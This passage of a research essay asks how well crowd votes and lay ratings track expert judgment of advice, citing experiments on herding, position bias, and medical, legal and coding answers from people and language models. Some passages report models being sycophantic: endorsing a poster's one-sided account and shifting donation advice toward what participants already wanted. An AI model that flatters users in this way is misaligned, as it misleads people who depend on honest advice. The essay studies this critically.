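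The difference doesn't show who gave better advice, and van Nuenen treats the community as a baseline rather than a standard of correctness. Commenters hear only one side of the story and often assume that the asker has money and somewhere else to live. Van Nuenen found that commenters agreed most on posts that fitted a familiar pattern, which were not necessarily the most serious. Controlling behaviour was the topic of 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts. Posts about cultural differences or emotional dependency seldom produced a consensus.

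### What "expert" means without an agreed standard

A man on r/relationship_advice had saved for eight years to buy a house and resented that his girlfriend, who earned less, could not contribute as much. The top comment called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved better. A relationship counsellor might help him work out what he wanted, but would have no special authority on whether he should value the house or the relationship more. If counsellors disagreed with the voters, neither group would necessarily be wrong.

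Other posts can be judged against a clearer professional standard. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. Domestic abuse services generally advise against couples counselling where there is abuse, partly because the victim may not be able to speak freely. They also warn that leaving can be dangerous without a safety plan. By that standard, the top comment was probably better than the model's answer, although the comment might still have been incomplete.

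A short answer can contain claims that need different kinds of judges. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, a commenter suggested 60/40 if the partner earned 50% more. Anyone can check that the arithmetic is correct, since 1.5 divided by 2.5 is 60%. An experienced counsellor might predict better than a stranger whether this split would prevent arguments. But no expert can settle whether couples should split rent by income at all, because that depends on what they think is fair.

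Researchers could use expert agreement to find out which questions have a professional standard. They might ask several counsellors to judge the answers in each thread independently and without seeing the scores. If the counsellors nearly always agreed about posts that described abuse but were divided about the man with the house savings, researchers could compare votes with the counsellors' judgment only for the abuse posts. Agreement alone would not prove the counsellors right, because people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

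The wording of the question can also change the result. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues asked 49 new raters to rank edited versions of replies to 25 of the posts. When the raters chose the best reply overall, they tended to favour Reddit comments that a language model had revised. When they considered the long-term benefit, they favoured GPT-4o's replies, revised in the same way. The raters and replies were the same both times, so anyone who cites either ranking as the expert verdict needs to say which question the raters were answering.

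Following up with the people who asked would provide better evidence about some of this advice. Researchers could randomly give people who want to stop procrastinating one of two popular answers and measure how much work they had done three months later. This would be much harder with advice to end a relationship, because researchers could not ethically tell people at random to leave, and even a year later, two people in similar circumstances might disagree about whether leaving was right.

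## How timing, position and earlier votes change the score

A score depends partly on what readers think of an answer and partly on how many of them see it and what they see beside it. Two equally good answers can get very different scores because one was posted earlier, stood higher on the page or got a lucky first vote. These influences are hard to separate from quality in ordinary voting data, since good answers also tend to attract early votes and rise to the top. Some researchers have therefore assigned votes or positions at random.

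### A false first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment with a news site where readers voted on each other's comments. It lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. Readers could not tell the false votes from real ones. Because the assignment was random, comments in the three groups should have been equally good on average.

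A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. A false downvote had no significant effect on final scores, because other readers corrected it with upvotes. An extra 25% would lift a comment from 8 points to 10, enough to overtake a comment with 9 points but not one with 40.

The effect also varied by topic. False upvotes raised scores for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no herding for economics, IT, entertainment or general news. Votes on technical advice might therefore be less prone to herding, but comments on IT news are not answers to programming questions, and the researchers could have missed a smaller effect.

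### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

| Where researchers added votes | Effect of an upvote on the mean score | Effect of a downvote on the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | No significant change |
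| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No significant change | 37% lower |

The result for comments matters most here because Reddit users give advice in comments, but it is also the least clear. A rank-based test showed that upvoted comments did better than the control group, but their mean score was not significantly higher.

The way each site orders comments may explain why downvotes did more damage on Reddit. The news site listed comments by date, so a false vote changed only the number readers saw. Reddit sorts comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so one early downvote in a long thread could hide a comment from the people who might have corrected its score.

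A newer field experiment, *Good Question!* (2026), randomly gave upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow. Each upvote made the question more visible and gave the asker ten reputation points, a 67% increase for the median user in the sample. The experiment studied how positive feedback affects people's contributions, so it does not directly test whether voters can pick out good answers.

### Cues in 250 communities

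In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed 23 million votes from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They calculated 12 features of each answer as it stood just before each vote, then estimated how well those features predicted which answer the voter would choose.

The strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread. Voters favoured answers that were long compared with the others, not long answers as such. The existing score added little to what position already predicted. Voters tended to choose answers that the asker would later accept, and were even more likely to choose them once the asker had accepted them.

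Voters relied more on position and relative length as the number of answers grew from two to 20. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people faced with many answers rely on simple cues instead of reading them all. But threads with many answers are usually older, and the pattern may instead arise because late voters are less careful. Askers relied on these cues even more than voters did.

These results don't measure correctness, because nobody graded the answers. Even if every voter were an expert who read the whole thread, the best answer would soon reach the top and keep getting most of the votes, so position would still predict votes very well. Longer answers may also be more complete. The change after acceptance is better evidence that voters respond to a cue, since the mark doesn't improve the answer. However, the mark could also affect the answer's position or coincide with the arrival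 of different voters.

### Moving the same answers around

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked paid workers to choose the most correct answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English. To separate position from quality, they shuffled the answers for each worker. Some workers saw no scores, while others saw invented scores, with the highest at the top.

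When workers saw eight answers with invented scores, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if position made no difference. When they saw two answers with invented scores, they chose the top one 58% of the time. Without scores, they still favoured the upper answers on pages with eight, but preferred the lower one on pages with two. The size of the invented score had no detectable effect beyond that of position.

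The same researchers also studied Stack Exchange, which listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, then began listing them in random order. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. In threads with 15 answers, its share of the votes for the pair was about 45% under the old rule and 35% under the new one. The 35% is an average of its shares in the upper and lower places, so its share in the lower place must have been about 25%, which means that moving up one place nearly doubled its chance of a vote.

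Position seems to matter more than displayed votes. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) asked people to vote for science stories they found interesting, and varied the order of the stories and whether earlier votes were visible. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) report in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* that the vote counts in this experiment affected popularity about half as much as position did.

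Dev and colleagues estimated the effects of position and early votes on three Stack Exchange sites, using differences in both that came from when people posted their answers. They found that ordinary regression understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of about two. Their method assumes that an answer's timing affects later votes only through its early votes and position. This is debatable, since someone who answers late may have read the earlier answers and improved on them.

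They also found that voters favoured answers from users with gold badges, which Stack Exchange awards for rare achievements. Hart and Sarma (2014), in *Perceptions of Answer Quality in an Online Technical Question and Answer Forum*, found no such effect when they showed 34 novice programmers the same answers with different reputations attached. But the sample was small, and the "low" reputations were around 20,000 points, enough to count as a trusted user on Stack Overflow.

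### How an early answer stays ahead

Suppose two people post equally good answers, A and B, an hour apart. One in ten readers of each answer upvotes it. In the first hour, 100 people visit the page and find only A, which gets ten votes. B starts with no votes, so the site places it below A. Everyone who visits after that reads the top answer, but only half go on to read the second. A therefore gets twice as many new votes as B and stays on top, where more people read it.

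| Period | Visitors | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, with only A on the page | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Afterwards, with A above B | 900 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 45 |

Ten votes of A's 55-vote lead come from the first hour, and the other 45 come from its place on the page. If the site had shuffled the two answers for each later visitor, A would have finished with about 78 votes and B with about 68. The example leaves out herding, in which readers are more willing to upvote the answer with the higher score. Herding would widen the gap.

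Early answers sometimes deserve the extra attention they get. Burghardt and colleagues cite research showing that the first answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations. When early answers are better, their extra exposure brings the crowd's ranking closer to the experts', even if voters can't tell which answers are better.

### Noise and bias

Now suppose that B is the better answer, and 15% of the people who read it upvote it, compared with 10% for A. If 50 people read each answer, A would still finish ahead about 18% of the time through luck, or *noise*. More votes average out the noise, so if 500 people read each answer, A would finish ahead less than 1% of the time.

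*Bias* pushes the score in the same direction however many people vote. If B starts below A, as in the table, B gets 7.5 votes per 100 visitors while A gets 10. A leads by about 100 votes to 68 after 1,000 visitors, and by about 1,000 to 743 after 10,000. To catch up from second place, B would have to get votes from more than 20% of its readers, twice A's rate.

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, measured this bias with questions that have a known answer, such as how many dots are in a picture. People chose the better of two answers in random order. They picked the top one 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% when the researchers labelled it the most popular. The following model fitted the choices well:

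chance of choosing the top answer = r/2 + (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)s)

In this model, a share r of people choose at random. Of the rest, a share p take the top answer regardless of quality, and the others judge the answers by quality. Of those who judge, a share s prefer the top answer. In simulations with r = 0.09 and p = 0.2, close to the values for labelled answers, a worse answer with a head start often stayed on top even after 20,000 votes.

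Suppose 60% of those who judge prefer the better answer. By the formula, it gets 66% of the votes if it is on top but only 48% if it is second. From second place, it would eventually make up a deficit of ten votes about half the time, but a deficit of 50 only about 3% of the time. Condorcet's theorem doesn't guarantee that the better answer will win here, because the votes are not independent. In this model, it is sure to win in the long run only if s, the share of those who judge who prefer it, is above 1/(2(1 − p)), or 62.5%.

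Noise can explain why votes and expert ratings agree poorly in quiet threads, where one or two votes decide the order. It doesn't explain well why a wrong answer leads by hundreds of votes. Exposure bias can explain such a lead if the wrong answer came first or got lucky early votes, but it would help a correct answer in the same position just as much. If voters favour a certain kind of wrong answer even when it is posted late and starts at the bottom, they probably like something about it or share a misconception. Even without noise or exposure bias, voters could still favour the advice not to worry about the changing mole.

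### Corrections and how well they work

Shuffling the answers so that each spends equal time at the top can reduce the effect of position. In the 2019 experiment on English questions, the researchers averaged each answer's popularity over all its positions. They compared the popularity of each question's two oldest answers on pages with two answers and on pages with eight. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.58 when pages showed no scores and 0.74 when they showed invented ones. This suggests that shuffling recovers a fairly stable preference, though not necessarily a correct one. Shuffling also puts poor answers at the top for some readers, so the researchers propose shuffling only at first and then sorting answers by popularity corrected for position.

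Sites could also hide scores until people have voted. In the dot-counting experiment, removing the "most popular" label cut the top answer's advantage over an even split from nine percentage points to two. Hiding scores may help less in long threads, because workers who saw eight answers favoured those nearer the top even without scores.

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested how well Reddit scores match independent choices in *GuessTheKarma*. They showed players pairs of Reddit images with the scores hidden and asked which image they preferred, collecting about 50 choices for each of 400 pairs. Most players preferred the higher-scoring image in only 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its subreddit, the figure rose to nearly 90%. If answers behave like images, preference pairs with close scores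 are a much less reliable record of what readers prefer than pairs with a wide gap.

A third approach is to compare answers with similar exposure. In the example where B is better, dividing each answer's later votes by its number of readers gives 10% for A and 15% for B, which correctly ranks B higher. Sites seldom publish how many people read each answer, so researchers have to estimate it. Developers can instead keep only pairs in which the later answer has the higher score, as one Reddit dataset does. This rule is cruder and doesn't remove the effect of a lucky first vote.

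*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) compares articles on Hacker News, a technology forum, that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Those that happened to start on the first page finished with a median score of 35, and those that started on the second page finished with a median of 5. Stoddard also estimated how many votes each article would have received with equal exposure. The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on five subreddits.

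Stoddard tested the method on data from an earlier experiment in which some listeners saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order. Estimates based on the first group closely matched the songs' relative popularity in the second. But on the forums, the method worked only for articles that got reasonable attention. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, so the correlations leave out most of the articles harmed by a lack of exposure.

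Burghardt and colleagues also designed an algorithm that accounts for each answer's position at the time of each vote. For example, if the better answer gets 48% of the votes from second place, the algorithm can use the formula to calculate that 60% of those who judged the answers preferred it. In simulations, it ranked answers at least as well as popularity did and was nearly always right after 20,000 votes. But the simulated voters followed the same model the algorithm assumes, and real voters may not.

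*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) argues that earlier methods could not correct for position bias and herding at the same time, and proposes a method for correcting both.

Stoddard defines quality as the votes an article would get with equal exposure, so even a perfect correction for exposure would show only what readers prefer. To find out how much the correction helps identify correct answers, researchers could have security experts grade whole Stack Overflow threads and compare those grades with the raw and corrected scores. If the corrected scores agreed much better with the experts, exposure would explain much of the gap between votes and expert judgment. If they agreed no better, the cause would more likely be what voters value or fail to notice.

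## Experiments in which lay people and experts judge the same answers

Votes reflect timing and position as well as readers' opinions. Researchers can remove those effects by asking lay people and experts to judge the same answers. For *Quality of health answers in social Q&A*, Oh, Yi and Worrall recruited 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of Yahoo! Answers to rate 400 health answers from the site. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness, politeness and empathy.

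### Manner and content

Users gave higher marks than librarians and nurses did on most of the criteria, but the groups did not differ significantly on politeness or empathy. If users were just more generous, they would probably have given higher marks on those two as well, so the groups seem to judge an answer's manner similarly but its content differently. Accuracy is harder to judge than politeness because it takes medical knowledge or time to look things up.

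But medical knowledge may not be the main reason for the gap. Librarians gave much the same ratings as nurses, except that nurses rated the credibility of sources higher. The two expert groups may also have worked more carefully than users. Worrall and Oh report in *The place of health information and socio-emotional support* that librarians and nurses took about three times as long as users in trial runs.

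The ratings can't show whether users and nurses would rank replies to the same question differently, because all 400 answers were "best answers" to separate questions. If users gave every answer half a point more than nurses did, the two groups would still produce identical preference pairs. With only one rating per answer from each group, the ratings also can't show how often two nurses would have agreed.

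### Programmers and early ChatGPT answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare pairs of answers, one from Stack Overflow and the other from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers had already checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them.

The programmers preferred the ChatGPT answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. With only 56 pairs, these percentages describe about 20 choices. The second figure also depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers were wrong. If three-quarters were, programmers who ignored correctness would have produced much the same result. But these programmers did consider correctness, since on average they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for it and ChatGPT's 3.21.

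The 12 programmers still failed to identify 39.34% of the incorrect answers, although all of them had tested code from at least one answer. As the theory predicts, they often missed errors when checking would have meant running the code in a full development environment or reading long documentation. Seven said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missing errors, but 12 people are too few to rule one out.

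Models have improved so much since then that the 52% error rate is now only of historical interest. In *DSArena* (2026), people chose between reports that AI agents had written after analysing data. They picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the one with more pages 68.9% of the time. Three language models judging a sample of the same comparisons did so 56.7% and 57.6% of the time on average, respectively. A report with more figures may contain more analysis, so the people were not necessarily wrong, and their disagreement with the models doesn't show which reports were better.

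### Legal advice with and without the source

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) measured how willing lay people in the UK were to rely on legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. They wrote 18 cases about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on the subreddit r/LegalAdviceUK. Three lawyers, one for each area, wrote one set of replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote another. Participants read nine replies from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

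| Experiment | Participants | Source shown | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, though by no more than half a point. The difference was smaller and no longer significant when the replies were labelled with their source. The evidence that the labels caused this change is weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was only 1.58 to 1 in favour of an effect.

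In the third experiment, 110 new participants tried to tell the two sources apart. Given one reply from each source, they would correctly pick the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The people in the first two experiments may therefore have had some idea of the source even without a label, but probably not a very accurate one.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, and no lawyers rated it. In one case, a council had rejected a metal fence that someone was building and told them to use timber. GPT-4o advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or colour. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled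 to build. Both replies were fluent and cited legislation, so a lay reader would have had little reason to doubt either.

### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

To test whether lay people notice errors, researchers first need to know which answers contain them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians then judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

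In the main experiment, 96 lay people each judged ten answers without knowing their source. The answers came from a pool of 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 by HealthTap's doctors.

| Lay people's judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
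| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Lay people called the low-accuracy answers valid almost as often as the high-accuracy ones. Suppose someone chooses between one answer of each kind by picking the one they consider valid, or by tossing a coin if they judge both the same. With these percentages, they would choose the more accurate answer only about 54% of the time. A developer would learn very little about accuracy from such choices. People might do better if they saw two answers to the same question side by side, since a contradiction could alert them to an error.

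The doctors' replies were harder to understand, and some were carelessly written. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, contained several typos, while GPT-3's reply to the same question was tidy. Lay people may have rated the doctors lower because of their writing rather than the quality of their medical advice.

The physicians' own grades may also be too harsh. At least three of the four knew that AI had written the answers they graded. When these three also rated the doctors' replies, they scored the AI's answers much lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap between their ratings. But if it did lower the grades, some of the "low accuracy" answers were better than that label suggests. An answer could also be classed as "low accuracy"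 with one "yes" and three "maybes", so a lay person who called it valid was not necessarily wrong.

### Doctors and chatbots on r/AskDocs

In the best-known comparison of doctors' and chatbots' answers, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) had clinicians rate physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a subreddit for medical questions. The clinicians judged 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. They also rated ChatGPT's replies more empathetic. Because they rated overall quality, a thorough, well-organised reply could do well even if it contained a mistake.

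In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed lay people the replies to 65 of the same questions. Each of the 1,454 participants read one reply and imagined being the patient. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Participants then rated the quality of the information from 1 to 5.

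| Actual source | Told it was a physician | Told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Physician | 3.22 | 3.10 |

The real source changed ratings by about 0.9 points and the label by about 0.2. Lay people, like the clinicians, therefore favoured ChatGPT's replies on average. But the two groups could still disagree about which of those replies are bad, and patients depend on that judgment.

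The result for the labels is less secure than the result for the replies. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed any of several checks, including whether they remembered who had supposedly written the reply. That left 978 people who had been told a physician wrote it and only 476 who had been told a chatbot did. If the groups began at a similar size, many more people failed the checks after reading the chatbot label, and those who remained may have been unusual.

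Newer models have also received better ratings than doctors on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged replies to health questions in ten areas, including empathy and whether the reply recognised uncertainty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got favourable ratings more than 90% of the time in nine areas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in seven. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians got unfavourable ratings at least 45% of the time in nine areas.

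Doctors can give better answers than a short reply on Reddit, however. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 with the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, where a senior physician approves every reply. Three clinicians, with one, four and 23 years of experience, read replies to 70 real questions without knowing the source. All three preferred the physicians' replies, although these were shorter, and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. For quality of information, the least experienced rater gave the physicians a median score of 5 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.

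The three raters co-wrote the study, and they agreed only weakly on which replies contained errors. Even so, their preference is hard to explain as just a liking for long, polite text among clinicians. Almost all the questions came from other physicians, who wanted specific advice about a patient's drugs. A general explanation that might help a worried patient would have been much less useful to them.

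### Patients and clinicians as raters

Studies that recruit both patients and clinicians often give them different tasks. In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, 30 dentists rated the professional quality of a set of replies and 50 patients rated how empathetic the replies were. If the two groups preferred different replies, this could be because they were asked different questions, not because they judge differently.

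Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, also had experts and lay people judge different qualities. Six clinicians rated the information quality and empathy of replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to their doctors, while 30 lay people rated how satisfied they were with the replies. The lay people gave AI replies 3.96 out of 5 and clinicians' replies 3.05. They were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, whereas the clinicians gave their highest ratings to those about endocrinology. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that satisfaction need not match clinical quality, but the lay scores were close, at 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology. With standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, chance could easily have reversed their order.

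In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three patients and three clinicians rated the same qualities in four consultations where ChatGPT played the doctor. Each group judged ChatGPT empathetic in ten of its 12 ratings, and patients scored its communication slightly higher than clinicians did. With only three people and 12 ratings in each group, the study is far too small to establish a general difference.

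Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave lay people and experts a more precise task. They had GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They asked 94 lay people and two raters from a university's counselling programme to look for three behaviours in the replies. *Soothing* comforts the person, *reframing* offers another way to see the situation, and *endorsement* agrees with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. An endorsing reply might tell someone who has quarrelled with their sister that she clearly doesn't respect them, which may feel supportive even though the model has heard only one side.

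The researchers counted a behaviour as present or absent only where both experts agreed, and compared these judgments with the majority view of about three lay raters.

| Behaviour | Lay raters saw it when it was present | Lay raters saw none when it was absent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 73% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% | 73% |

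Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters tend to miss endorsement, because they found only 18 of 30 instances. But of the three behaviours, endorsement was also the one they were least likely to report when it was absent. They seem to have needed stronger evidence to call something endorsement, whereas they often reported soothing that neither expert had found. Averaged over cases where the behaviour was present and cases where it was absent, their accuracy was about the same for all three behaviours, and well above the 50% expected from guessing.

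Experts also found endorsement difficult to judge. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of kappa that accounts for the size of disagreements, was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement. Average lay and expert endorsement scores agreed at 0.41. The two endorsement figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging removes some individual error, but they make it hard to attribute the disagreement between the groups entirely to lay people.

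When the researchers told GPT-5.6 to reply as a close friend, it endorsed the poster's account more and reframed it less than when they told it to reply as a therapist. Lay people rated the two versions almost equally helpful overall, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a model on these ratings would therefore do little to correct it for endorsing too readily. However, the difference in endorsement was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and sometimes the poster's account is right. Nobody followed up with the posters to see whether either kind of reply would have helped or harmed them.

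### Length, confidence and tone

Doctors' answers and models' answers differ in many ways at once. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied length and accuracy separately. They had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers to 40 general questions, each about 100 or about 50 words long, with and without deliberate errors. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The raters were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no particular knowledge of the subjects.

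Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Expected choice | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer over long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer over long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Long correct answer over short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
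| Short correct answer over long answer with one minor error | 35% | 35% |

The experts were much better at rejecting major errors, but they favored longer answers about as much as the crowdworkers did. Both groups tended to prefer a long answer with a minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, to a short correct one. This preference may be reasonable if the longer answer is more useful despite the error. The experts made only 200 comparisons in all, so their percentages are rough.

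Lay people sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compares experts' reasons for their choices with those of crowdworkers who had rated answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. The crowdworkers tended to prefer short, specific answers, even though these might be incomplete. Experts mentioned completeness twice as often and paid more attention to factual accuracy. The crowdworkers mostly checked facts against the documents that came with an answer, and they couldn't learn from these what the answer had left out.

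In the legal experiments, too, people were more willing to act on the model's replies, which averaged 124 words, than on the lawyers', which averaged 170. Kim and colleagues' results suggest one explanation for the mixed evidence, which is that readers may dislike an answer that seems too brief without wanting every answer to be as long as possible. Clinicians' replies averaged only 254 characters, about two sentences, and people were more satisfied with the longer ones. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters, and their length had no clear effect on satisfaction.

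A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed language models to give more or less assertive answers. Crowdworkers generally found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap widened when the answers were more assertive. Complicated language had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers used their own checks as the expert standard, so the comparison can't show how many errors they also missed because of a confident tone.

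Tone and structure are harder to separate from content. In a study by Ruben and colleagues, trained students coded the replies from r/AskDocs for 13 features, without being told that any came from a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 2.42 for seeming hurried and ChatGPT's scored 1.11. ChatGPT's replies were also more structured and showed more signs of listening, but they contained more medical information too (2.07 against 1.51). Raters might therefore have chosen the same replies whether they cared only about the information or only about the manner.

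Clinicians respond to tone as well. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combines ratings by patients, clinicians and others, and finds that AI has an advantage in empathy of about one standard deviation. This matters because kind answers aren't always the safest. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher ratings for empathy sometimes came with less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

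Experts thus seem to share many of lay people's preferences, and knowing the source of an answer can sway them too. But they can sometimes see that a well-written answer is wrong. In the earlier example of the changing mole, a dermatologist might find the reassuring reply as clear and kind as the patient does, but would still reject it.

### Preferring advice and acting on it

Most of these experiments record what people think of an answer or what they say they would do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also measured a decision with real money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with an OpenAI model, some with another participant, and some got no advice. The human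 advisers were ordinary participants, so the experiment compares AI advice with lay advice, not expert advice.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Words from the adviser per conversation | 525 | 65 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, with differences of roughly 0.9 to 1 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

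People may still take AI advice into account. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested an average donation of £36.70 and the humans £35.90, so following either would have led to much the same decision. The participants who got advice had also stated a preference before the chat, and it strongly predicted their final choice. Someone who has no idea whether a rash is dangerous or a deadline has passed may rely much more on an adviser. The £97 was also only a possible prize, which may have made the decision seem less serious.

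The conversations may have affected the AI's advice more than they did the participants' decisions. When Maier and colleagues asked the model, with no prior conversation, how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats, it suggested giving far less, and the researchers think it was accommodating the participants' views. Experts who grade a model's answers to isolated questions might therefore approve of advice that the same model would not give to someone who had already said what they wanted to do.

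## Experiments in which groups of lay people match experts

Lay people who often miss errors on their own may still do well as a group, because averaging many ratings cancels out the mistakes they don't share. Several experiments have tested this by asking groups to judge accuracy directly and comparing their average ratings with those of experts.

### Small groups and professional fact-checkers

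Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, for example because they were spreading widely or seemed likely to be false. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening, taking about 36 seconds per article.

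The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When groups of lay people were balanced between Democrats and Republicans and could see each article's publisher, the average rating of eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average rating of 22 people had a correlation of 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced group can match professional fact-checkers.

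This comparison slightly favours the lay people. The researchers compared them with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings, but compared the fact-checkers with each other one at a time. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the other three, they would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the three. The group of 22 was therefore probably a little worse than one more fact-checker, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

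The groups did best where the experts agreed. All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. Although individual lay people often got it wrong, groups of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't 86% of the time. This figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

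### Fresh stories and time to search

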